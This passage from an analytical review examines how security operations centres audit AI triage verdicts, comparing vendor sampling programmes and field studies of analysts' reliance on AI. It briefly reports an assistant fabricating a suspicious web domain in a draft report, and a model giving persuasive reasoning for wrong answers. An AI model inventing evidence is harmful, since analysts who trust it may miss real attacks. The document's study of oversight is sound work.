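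The sample sizes come from ISO 2859-1, the factory sampling standard, but Peters and Hencinski describe its acceptance quality limit (AQL) incorrectly. They set a limit of "no more than four defects". In the standard, an AQL of 4 means 4%, and a table converts that percentage into a number of defects. MalcomVetter reproduces the table in *Introducing AQL (Acceptable Quality Limits) for Cybersecurity*. At an AQL of 4, a sample of 20 passes with at most two defects.

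The mistake makes the test much easier to pass. If one alert in five had a defect, the day's alerts would pass about 63% of the time with a limit of four, but only about 20% of the time with a limit of two. Expel applies the same limit to its sample of three incidents, so all three could be defective and still pass if each had only one defect. Expel's software may use the correct numbers, with the error only in the description.

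Expel's audit showed that analysts were investigating alerts from Amazon's cloud service in different ways and that their hand-typed reports contained many errors, so Expel automated both tasks. Common faults like these are easy to find in a small sample, but a single missed attack among 500 alerts would have only a 4% chance of being in the day's sample. The audit also covers only the alerts that reach analysts, so it can't find an attack among the events that the software discarded.

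### Applying the method to AI verdicts

Wirespeed, the company MalcomVetter co-founded, uses the standard to check the automated verdicts in its monitoring service. It counts a missed attack as a critical defect, a false alarm as a major one, and a wrong supporting detail as a minor one. One critical defect fails the whole batch, and someone then has to review every item by hand.

MalcomVetter recommends starting with small batches for this reason. In his example, the reviewer checks 20 of 100 alerts, then checks the other 80 if the sample fails. The invented SOC could divide its 8,000 auto-closed alerts into 80 such batches. It would then have a 59% chance of finding at least one of its four missed attacks each week, and a failed batch would add only 60 hours of work. But the routine sample would grow to 1,600 alerts, which would take 1,200 hours a week to review even if no batch failed.

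Intezer, which sells AI alert triage, checks its own product every week. In *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC*, Tevet (2025) says the company's analysts evaluate a random 5% of the alerts the system processes. Customers can also approve or reject a verdict with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Tevet, who runs Intezer, says the two sources together give a margin of error below 2% at a 95% confidence level.

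Like the margins used in legal document review, that margin is too wide to show whether the system catches attacks, which make up only 0.5% of the invented SOC's alerts. Tevet says Intezer also tracks accuracy on true positives separately. That is more useful, but a random 5% sample of the invented SOC's alerts would include only two or three attacks a week.

Customers' ratings can't make up for this shortage, because customers choose which verdicts to rate and probably look more often at alerts the system escalated than at alerts it closed. Intezer's system escalated only 3.81% of alerts in 2024. The ratings may reveal errors worth fixing, but only the random sample can be used to calculate a margin of error.

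A company like Intezer can combine samples from many customers, which lets it see more missed attacks than a single SOC can. But the average across customers could still look good when the model performs poorly on one customer's unusual network. Each customer would need to know how many of its own alerts were in the sample.

Dropzone AI, which also sells AI triage, says that it applies ISO 2859-1 to its own system's investigations. Security analysts periodically review samples, and the company tracks precision and recall as rolling averages over several time frames. It does not publish these figures. Andrew Jerry, the employee who describes the programme, used to be a senior analyst at Expel, so the two companies may not have arrived at the idea independently.

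Rolling averages suit rare errors because most weekly samples contain no missed attacks and, on their own, would suggest perfect recall. But a twelve-week average responds slowly when an update makes the model worse. If the number of missed attacks doubled overnight, the average would be only about 8% higher a week later. Dropzone says it compares short and long time frames after each update, but the short ones contain too few missed attacks to reveal such a change reliably.

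### InfoGuard's quotas and error classes

The most detailed account of auditing AI analyses comes from InfoGuard, a company that runs a SOC for its customers. Bortoluzzi describes an application that InfoGuard now uses in its own operations. It works as follows:

1. The application groups cases by the type of sensor that raised them and by how critical they are.
2. Each group has its own review quota, and critical cases have a much higher chance of selection.
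3. The application draws cases at random each calendar week, so nobody can influence the choice.
4. A reviewer works through each case with a mandatory checklist.
5. A dashboard shows the share of cases reviewed, the findings in each group, the rejection rate and the time spent.

InfoGuard sorts errors into three classes. Class A covers errors that could cause real harm, such as overlooking a serious incident or breaking a rule that requires escalation. Class B covers serious faults without immediate security consequences, such as a justification that nobody can follow, and Class C covers procedural errors. If a case has several errors, the worst one determines its class, so a case with an overlooked serious incident is Class A even if its other errors are procedural.

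Each class has its own AQL, which Bortoluzzi correctly defines as a proportion. If a type of work fails often, its samples get larger and its limits stricter, while a long run of good results allows lighter checks. Reviewers' findings also go to the people who maintain guidelines, train analysts and write the model's instructions.

This design avoids several problems in the other programmes by separating missed attacks from sloppy reports, checking important cases more often and reporting each group's findings separately. It still depends on how InfoGuard decides which cases are critical. If the AI's assessment affects that decision, an attack the AI rates as trivial will fall into the group with the lowest quota. Bortoluzzi doesn't explain how the company makes this decision, and gives neither the quotas nor the results.

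### When software reviews every ticket

Software can also do the auditing. The consultancy PwC says SOCs usually review about 10% of their closed tickets, while its AI agent reviews them all. The agent compares each ticket with the client's procedures and with published security frameworks, then scores it and flags any gaps. People confirm or correct what it flags. PwC says this cuts hands-on quality review to about an hour a week.

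PwC argues that a sample can catch one analyst's lapse, but that it is hard to tell from a sample whether the lapse is part of a wider pattern. Its example is a phishing procedure that analysts apply inconsistently in nearly a third of cases, a problem it says sampling could miss for months. That is a poor example, because sampling finds common faults quickly. If analysts closed 60 phishing tickets in a month, a 10% sample would contain six, with a 91% chance that at least one showed the fault. Reviewing every ticket is more useful for finding rare faults.

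Someone also needs to check how well the software catches rare faults. If people see only the tickets it flags, they can correct its false alarms but won't learn which bad tickets it passed. The SOC then has the same problem with the auditing software as it had with its triage model, whose closed alerts nobody opened. Even if the software checks every ticket, a person would still have to review a random sample of those it passed to estimate how many errors remain.

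Checking that a ticket followed procedure also doesn't establish that its verdict is right. An analyst can complete every required step and still dismiss a real attack, particularly if the decisive log was missing from the start. Software that reads only the finished ticket is unlikely to detect the mistake.

Expel has moved in the same direction since 2021. The company says in *How does SOC quality management balance speed and accuracy?*, updated in June 2026, that AI-assisted review now covers all its analysts' work instead of random samples. It still considers human review of the findings essential. It also advises SOCs to track "near misses", which are incidents that analysts caught through only one alert, because a single mistake would have let the attacker through. This usefully supplements an audit because a team can count near misses without finding a missed attack.

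### Whether the auditor sees the verdict

The table compares the programmes as the companies describe them.

| Programme | What it covers | Who checks | Amount | Blind check? | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expel, 2021 | Human analysts' work | An inspector from its own team | 20 of about 500 alerts a day, plus investigations and incidents | No, the inspector assesses the finished work | Correct defects, then train analysts or automate the task |
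| Wirespeed | Automated verdicts | Not stated | 20 in a batch of 100, as an example | Not stated | Review the whole batch by hand |
| Intezer | AI-triaged alerts | Its own analysts | 5% of alerts, with weekly validation | Not stated | Look for patterns in the errors and change the system |
| Dropzone AI | AI investigations | Security analysts | Not stated | Not stated, but the review covers the AI's reasoning | Improve the weak categories |
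| InfoGuard | AI-supported cases | Reviewers with a checklist | Weekly quotas by sensor and criticality | Not stated, but the review covers the AI's justification | Check more closely, and change guidelines, training or instructions |
| PwC | Analysts' tickets | An AI agent, then people for what it flags | Every ticket | No, the agent reads the finished ticket | Confirm or correct the finding, then fix procedures or training |

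None of the companies says that its auditors judge an alert before seeing the verdict. Auditors who also grade the AI's reasoning have to read it, but they could record their own verdict first.

Results from Microsoft's trial of its own phishing agent suggest that the order could matter a great deal. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, the researchers created the agent's two errors in each queue by reversing its verdicts on one malicious and one harmless email and attaching plausible justifications.

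| | Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts | Analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a malicious email that the agent called benign | 46% | 17% |
| Cleared a harmless email that the agent called benign | 86% | 65% |
| Flagged a harmless email that the agent called malicious | 54% | 48% |

The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant, but the third is not. Seeing a wrong benign verdict made analysts almost three times as likely to miss the attack. This is the most direct evidence so far that professional security analysts over-rely on an AI's benign verdicts, although each analyst faced only one such case. The agent also put the emails it called malicious at the top of the queue, so their order may have contributed to the missed attacks.

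Microsoft instead takes the result to mean that having analysts review the emails its product closes as benign would add little protection, because analysts tend to agree with the agent anyway. That argument holds only if analysts see the agent's verdict before judging the email themselves. Analysts who worked without AI caught 83% of these attacks, so a review that hides the verdict could provide much of the protection that an ordinary review loses.

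Blind checks would also produce more false alarms, though. The analysts without AI flagged 35% of the harmless emails that the agent had classified correctly, compared with 14% for those who saw its verdicts. If auditors made false alarms at these rates, 400 blind checks would send about 140 harmless alerts to a second reviewer, compared with 56 if the auditors saw the verdicts. The trial's scoring probably encouraged analysts to flag emails when in doubt, since correctly identifying a malicious email earned four times as many points as correctly identifying a harmless one.

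### Agreement figures that companies publish as accuracy

CrowdStrike sells an AI triage agent called Charlotte and runs a monitoring service whose analysts use it. In February, CrowdStrike (2025) announced that Charlotte agreed with those analysts' decisions more than 98% of the time. In December, CrowdStrike (2025) advertised "over 98% decision accuracy" and explained in a footnote that accuracy meant agreement with the same team's decisions.

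Agreement with experts is a reasonable measure if the experts are usually right and decide independently. But CrowdStrike trained Charlotte on the team's past decisions, so the model could have learned the analysts' mistakes and would score well for repeating them. The analysts now review Charlotte's output during their daily work, and CrowdStrike says they continuously validate and score its decisions. If they see its verdict first and defer to it, the score will rise. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether the analysts saw Charlotte's verdicts before making the decisions used in its comparison.

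Anthropic reports a similar figure for eSentire, another monitoring company, which uses its Claude models. *eSentire scales elite cybersecurity expertise with Claude in Amazon Bedrock*, an Anthropic customer story promoting Claude, says Claude's decisions matched those of eSentire's most senior experts in 95% of 1,000 real investigations. AWS, which sells access to Claude, specifies that these were endpoint cases, meaning alerts from laptops and servers. The roughly 50 disagreements would be the most informative part of the test, but neither company says who was right or how many involved real attacks.

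Elastic's account of its own SOC shows how the meaning of an agreement figure can change. Elastic measures its AI's "correctness" as the share of cases in which the AI's verdict matches the analyst's reason for closing the case. It reports that this share rose from 60% to 92% after the team gave the AI more information, including instructions for each detection rule and the outcomes of earlier cases.

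When the figure was 60%, analysts had stopped reading the AI's summaries because they didn't trust them, so their decisions were largely independent of the AI. Now they read the summary and can close the case with a button labelled "AI Correct". The AI may have improved a lot, but analysts also became more likely to follow it, and both changes raise the figure. Elastic could separate the two effects by hiding the AI's verdict from analysts on a random share of cases.

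To reach a verdict, Elastic's system also looks up how analysts closed earlier cases from the same rule, and its instructions tell the AI to treat those decisions as the truth. If an analyst accepts a wrong benign verdict with one click, then the next time the rule fires, the AI will find a human decision that the activity was harmless, even though that decision came from the AI. An audit would need to correct the old case records as well as the model.

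Some published accuracy figures rely on customer feedback rather than audits. Red Canary, which investigates alerts for its customers, claims 99.6% accuracy for its service. Astle explains in *Incorporating AI agents into SOC workflows* that customers reported problems with 291 of almost 70,000 threats the company had detected in a year. The figure covers only threats Red Canary reported to customers, so missed attacks don't lower it.

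In the trial paper, Microsoft reports much lower figures for its own phishing agent, with precision and recall both close to 80% on large random samples. About 12% of the emails in the company's random sample were malicious, so at 80% recall the agent would close about 24 malicious emails per 1,000 reported, and no one would review them. Microsoft took these measurements before the product's general release and expected it to improve.

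Microsoft's marketing uses more favourable figures, such as the claim that the agent "identified 6.5X more malicious alerts". In the trial, that figure was the increase in malicious emails found per minute of analyst time, calculated assuming the agent made no mistakes. The gain was about threefold with precision and recall of 80% and a fifth of emails malicious. Microsoft has since extended the agent to some identity and cloud alerts, but the trial tested it only on phishing emails.

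### The search for judge-first and disagreement review in use

None of these companies describes a judge-first workflow for live alerts. In Red Canary's verdict-first workflow, the AI agent investigates a suspicious login, then an analyst reviews and validates its findings. Elastic collects disagreements between analysts and the AI and uses them to improve the AI's instructions. The analyst's decision stands, and no one else checks who was right before the case closes.

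The closest equivalent is shadow mode, in which a new model gives verdicts on live alerts while analysts work without seeing them. UnderDefense's *AI SOC Deployment Playbook*, which promotes the company's own services, lists shadow mode as the first of three stages before a model may act by itself. Because the analysts reach their verdicts independently, the team can compare them fairly with the model's.

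The shadow-mode comparison ends when the model starts closing alerts. UnderDefense (2026) says its platform automatically closes at least 95% of investigations as false positives and that people review the rest. If the model or attackers' methods later change, the shadow-mode results could become outdated. A team could avoid this by permanently keeping a small random share of alerts in shadow mode.

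Konfirmity describes a more continuous process in its product, which grants or withdraws the AI's permission to act based on analysts' reviews of its past decisions. The product sets permission separately for each type of alert and each client. When the AI lacks permission, the product still records what the AI would have done, so a team can compare its decisions with the analysts'. Withdrawing permission for one type of alert after a failed audit is practical because the AI can keep closing the types it handles well. But analysts who approve decisions without checking them would help the AI gain permission it shouldn't have.

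These accounts show that a SOC can draw random samples every day or week, grade the errors and use the findings to change how it works. None of the companies reports how often its analysts accepted wrong AI verdicts and rejected correct ones, with and without the audit, so the accounts don't establish whether auditing leads analysts to rely on AI more appropriately. Expel has tracked its daily pass rate since March 2020, but even a steady improvement could come from better software, more experienced analysts or easier alerts.

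## Fieldwork and interviews in working security teams

Company accounts include little about what analysts do when the AI is wrong. Some researchers have tried to find out by working alongside analysts, reading their logs or interviewing them. The studies below show how people use AI when alerts are real and time is short, but none measured how often analysts followed a wrong verdict.

### An AI companion in a university SOC

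*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues (September 2026), reports on 14 months of fieldwork in the SOC of a large university. Two doctoral students joined as tier 1 analysts, worked regular shifts and kept notes. They saw analysts spend much of each shift copying values from one system, pasting them into the next and waiting. Deciding whether an alert was a real attack took little of their time. The researchers therefore built an assistant, the Companion, to gather the evidence.

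The analyst gives the Companion a ticket number. It retrieves the alert, checks outside addresses against threat-intelligence services, searches the logs for the internal machine involved and traces that machine to its owner. It then drafts a report with a verdict, a recommendation and the evidence. The Companion can only read from the SOC's systems, so it can't close a ticket or disable an account.

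For the last four months, the researchers offered the Companion for voluntary use to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered experienced. Six analysts ran 108 tickets through it between late April and the end of July, and three of them handled 100 of those tickets. The workflow was verdict-first because the draft came with a verdict.

The researchers compared each draft with the report that the analyst filed. Analysts reused the Companion's text in 98 of the 108 closing reports (91%), including 35 in which they kept it almost word for word. They kept its verdict on 72 tickets (67%) and its recommendation on 74 (69%). They therefore accepted the Companion's judgment less often than the 91% suggests. On many tickets they kept its investigation and cut the last few sentences, which recommended an action.

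### Evidence that looks like an analyst's own

Hardly anyone used the Companion at first. It reported its lookup results as text, and analysts were unwilling to rely on the text even though it was correct. One insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. Analysts always attached screenshots of the pages they had consulted to their own reports, so the researchers made the software open the page behind each lookup and attach a screenshot. The language model can't make up these screenshots the way it can make up text.

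Analysts used the Companion on three tickets in the four weeks before this change and on 105 afterwards. They kept at least some of its screenshots in 90% of the later reports. In the last four weeks of the usage record, they used it on almost half of the SOC's tickets.

Banstola and colleagues conclude that output must be verifiable as well as accurate, meaning an analyst can confirm a claim without redoing the investigation. If checking takes as long as investigating, the analyst has no reason to use the tool. Evidence laid out like a manual investigation is quick to check because analysts already know how to read it.

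This is a plausible explanation for the rise in use, though three tickets are a poor baseline and the researchers also changed other things, including the layout of the draft. It is also a sensible design aim, because analysts are more likely to check a verdict if checking takes seconds.

But a screenshot only confirms what one lookup returned. In one alert, a Windows computer had contacted a harmless service that reports a visitor's internet address. The alert's background notes linked to an example of malware that uses such services. The Companion looked up that example and wrote its report as though the malware were on the computer. A genuine screenshot of that lookup would not have supported the report's claim. A screenshot also cannot show a search that the Companion never ran. On 12 tickets, analysts had to add details about the device, user or traffic that the Companion's tools had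 failed to find.

In another draft, the Companion named a suspicious web domain that appeared neither in the alert nor in any lookup. The analyst caught the fabrication by asking where the domain had come from. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant, but they recorded no other fabrications in the 108 tickets, and one case is too few to estimate how often analysts would catch them.

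### Why reuse can't separate justified trust from overreliance

The published counts allow us to work out how the analysts responded to each kind of verdict.

| Companion's draft verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The analysts lowered the severity on 34 of the 36 tickets where they changed the verdict, and they never overruled a benign verdict. Their agreement rate of 67% may therefore not mean that they were thinking independently.

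The analysts often had good reasons to lower the severity. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain alerts that they closed as benign concerned Cloudflare tunnels, which make a private computer reachable from the internet. Attackers use these tunnels, but so do students working on their own projects. The analysts knew how common the tunnels were on this campus, information that the Companion lacked. That knowledge could also lead them to dismiss a tunnel that an attacker had opened.

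The 38 benign verdicts don't show whether analysts checked carefully or not at all. If the Companion's benign verdicts were wrong as rarely as in the invented SOC, about one time in 293, there would be only a 12% chance that even one of the 38 was wrong, so the record would probably look the same whether analysts checked every verdict or none.

Two features of the study make the record even harder to interpret. Analysts chose which tickets to give the Companion, and may have kept the unusual ones for themselves. Nobody independently judged whether the verdicts were right, and the analysts' own verdicts can't serve as the correct answers because they had read the Companion's reasoning first. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge both limits and suggest hiring independent analysts to redo some of the tickets.

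Disagreement review would not have filled the gap. It would have sent 36 tickets, a third of the total, to another reviewer, but none of those tickets had a benign draft.

On 26 tickets, the analyst also deleted the Companion's statement of uncertainty from the report and closed the alert as benign. An auditor who read only the closing report would not know that the verdict had been in doubt.

Analysts could also write their own instructions for the Companion. On tickets where they did, they reused a median of 98% of the draft, compared with 70% under the original instructions. Banstola and colleagues argue that people become more comfortable trusting an AI that they have shaped. Part of the difference may come from layout, since analysts could ask for reports in the format they liked. But the instructions also set the order of the checks and when to stop pursuing a line of inquiry. An analyst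 who tends to stop looking too early could write instructions that make the Companion do the same, and would then find its reports convincing.

### Time saved, and time not spent checking

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the Companion saved its three heaviest users 30% to 50% of their time per ticket.

| Analyst | Median time with the Companion | Analyst's estimate of time by hand | Analyst's estimate of the saving |
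|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes | About half |
| A3 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a new kind of alert | About 40% |
| A5 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for routine tickets, 20 to 30 for complex ones | 10 minutes per ticket |

Nobody timed the manual work, so the savings depend on the analysts' own estimates. The times with the Companion include interruptions, which makes it look slower than it was. But analysts may have given it the easier tickets, which would make it look faster. A5 saved time only if most of those 19 tickets were complex.

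Analysts also save time when they stop checking, so a SOC can't count the whole saving as a benefit until it knows whether the error rate changed. A2 said the Companion left more time to go into depth on each ticket, which would be a good use of the time saved, but the ticket records don't show whether analysts used it that way.

These manual times are much shorter than the 45 minutes assumed for the invented SOC. At 15 minutes each, that SOC's 2,000 alerts would take 500 hours to investigate instead of 1,500. A judge-first workflow would take much less time in a SOC whose alerts are quick to investigate, though the AI could also save less time there.

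### How practitioners expect review to lapse

Banstola and colleagues say their observations seem to ease the worry that analysts will trust AI too much. The practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) were more concerned. The 25 interviewees, who included analysts, engineers and managers at 17 organisations, had all used language models. They rated five risks: invented information, bias, declining performance over time, data leaks and overreliance. Overreliance received the highest rating in almost all interviews, mainly because it could let an attack through. One head of security said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

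The researchers chose the five risks themselves, so the ranking doesn't show what participants would have put first without a list. The list also left out attacks on the model, such as instructions that an attacker hides in its input. Many participants raised such attacks unprompted.

A SOC manager predicted how review could disappear. People find that language models work in daily life, then start using them in security operations, where they also work. At some point, someone skips a review because it is easier. As this keeps happening, the model makes more and more of the decisions without anybody noticing. The manager did not report seeing this happen, but it is plausible because skipping a review would rarely have a visible consequence.

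Participants named several other causes. Analysts with less expertise trust automated suggestions more, tired people have less energy to be critical, and a heavy workload makes it tempting to accept the model's answer unchecked. A model can also explain a wrong answer coherently. Some of these pressures come with the job. *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, describes SOCs as high-stress places where analysts manage several tasks at once.

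A few participants admitted that they don't always verify the model's output. The true number could be higher, since Thurner and colleagues warn that people may have overstated how thoroughly they check. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines practitioners' discussions on Reddit, where no researcher was asking the questions. Banstola and colleagues report that research of this kind also finds substantial use of language models alongside concerns about reliability and verification.

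### The safeguards practitioners use and propose

Most of Thurner and colleagues' participants wanted a person to verify the model's output before it takes effect, and described this as normal practice. At one company, experienced colleagues cross-check the output by hand. The SOC manager expected people to skip human review, so a team that depends on it needs a way to tell whether it is still happening.

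Some participants proposed two-person approval, known as the four-eyes principle. One analyst gave the example of a playbook (a set of response steps), which a team releases only after at least two people approve it. This is practical because a team approves a playbook once and uses it many times. Few SOCs could spare a second person for every alert, and a second reviewer who saw the first person's approval and the model's verdict might go along with both.

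Other participants suggested having a second model check the first, which helps less if both models miss the same things. Many wanted the model to give its reasoning and sources, but an engineer pointed out that its reasoning can be persuasive even when its answer is wrong.

Teams had adopted few of the technical safeguards. Participants in almost every interview mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question, but only one reported using it. Thurner and colleagues label a claim "experience-based" if even one participant had relevant experience. Reviewers for the conference where the paper will appear warned that this label can make practices look more established than they are.

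A majority also thought that models should err towards false alarms and leave the final decision to people. This makes sense if a missed attack does far more harm than an unnecessary check. Suppose the invented SOC adjusted its model to catch 45 of the 50 attacks instead of 40, and the share of harmless alerts it flagged rose from 2% to 6%. The model would then flag about 640 alerts as malicious each week, and only one in 14 would be an attack, compared with one in six before.

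The benefit would depend on analysts continuing to take those verdicts seriously. It would disappear if they grew used to false alarms and wrongly dismissed five more attacks as a result. The university SOC shows how this might begin. The Companion marked many alerts as uncertain, and analysts routinely deleted the uncertainty and closed the alert. They may have been right each time, but people get used to ignoring a model's doubts when many of them are unnecessary.

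### What analysts ask a chatbot for

Analysts in an earlier deployment seem to have kept decisions for themselves. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analyses 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the monitoring company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts had volunteered for a pilot and could use the chatbot however they liked, as long as they didn't enter confidential data. The chatbot had no access to the company's security systems.

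The most common task was understanding a computer command (31% of queries), often with a question such as "what does this do". Another 22% concerned writing or editing text, and 11% concerned code. Conversations were short, and three-quarters of those with more than one query had only two or three. Use varied widely, with one analyst sending about 600 queries while 34 of the 45 were light users.

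*LLMs in the SOC* concludes that analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and made the decisions themselves. Digitalisation World's *Enhancing cybersecurity with ChatGPT-4* reports that only 4% of requests were for a direct answer. About half were in the phishing experiment by Tariq and colleagues, though the whole task was classifying emails.

The 4% measures how often analysts asked for a verdict, not how often they received or followed one. When an analyst asked what a command did, GPT-4 often inferred its purpose, pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended next steps. An analyst who read that a command was routine and closed the alert would have relied on the model's judgment without asking for it.

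The researchers did not systematically code GPT-4's answers, check whether they were right, or link them to analysts' decisions, so the queries can't show whether the analysts relied on the model too much. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study*, a statement from the Australian science agency behind the research, announces a follow-up that will use two years of data to compare analysts' experiences with the logs.

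The university logs suggest a similar gap between what people say and what they do. When the researchers asked what would make A3 trust the Companion more, A3 wanted to see how it had reached its conclusion. Yet analysts sent follow-up messages on only 17 of the 108 tickets, asking for raw evidence six times and for an explanation once. They may still have checked its work, because the interface displayed every step and they could read it without asking. A SOC could learn more by recording whether analysts open the evidence before they close a ticket, although they could open it without examining it.

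### CyberAlly and the decision to check less

Mohsin and colleagues illustrate their framework of autonomy levels with a case report on CyberAlly, an assistant also described in *CyberAlly* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The assistant sorted alerts, suggested responses and created tickets for a team defending a simulated port. Attackers tried to falsify readings from depth sensors, disrupt a conveyor belt that loads iron ore and interfere with a driverless train. Each exercise involved four attackers and ten defenders.

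In one exercise, the defenders resolved most incidents within 20 to 40 minutes, which Mohsin and colleagues credit to the AI assistant CyberAlly. To know how much it helped, we'd need times from a comparable team that faced the same attacks without it. The defenders also knew someone was attacking them, unlike analysts on an ordinary shift. The case report shows that a team can fit such an assistant into its tools during an exercise, but it is weak evidence about reliance in a working SOC.

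Analysts at first verified CyberAlly's decisions "while trust was being established", and the report's framework lets the AI take more actions by itself as trust grows. The SOC manager in Thurner and colleagues' study described almost the same sequence as a risk. Reducing checks is reasonable if the team has measured the AI's errors and found them acceptably rare, but if people have only become more comfortable with the AI, the team may be making overreliance part of its official process.

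### Students, junior staff and responsibility

Many SOCs want AI to help their least experienced analysts, but some of Thurner and colleagues' participants said that only experts can reliably spot its errors. The university SOC gave the Companion only to analysts with at least six months' experience, to reduce the chance that they would miss wrong information, so the results there may not apply to new recruits.

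Most of the SOC's analysts were students who worked 10 to 20 hours a week and stayed for one or two years. The busiest user ran 42 tickets through the Companion in about three months. With one benign verdict in 293 wrong, an analyst working at that pace would see a wrong one about every 21 months, even if every draft verdict were benign. Many students would leave before they had a chance to catch one. The SOC also had only two full-time analysts and two managers to supervise the students, so sending a third of the tickets to a senior reviewer would be a heavy burden.

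It is often unclear who would answer for a missed attack. Thurner and colleagues interviewed a head of security who asked whether it would be the analyst, the SOC manager, the head of security or the vendor, and added that customers would want accountability. Other participants said that analysts feel less responsible when they share a decision with an AI. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) notes that evaluations of AI tools mostly measure how well the system performs, which leaves it unclear how the tools change analysts' decisions and accountability.

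Analysts at the university were responsible for the tickets they closed, and they used the Companion at their own risk because management had not officially approved it. Banstola and colleagues say some caution was to be expected. Official approval might make analysts less careful, because they could reasonably think someone else had vouched for the tool. A2 was already saying "I don't work tickets without the Companion" near the end of the study.
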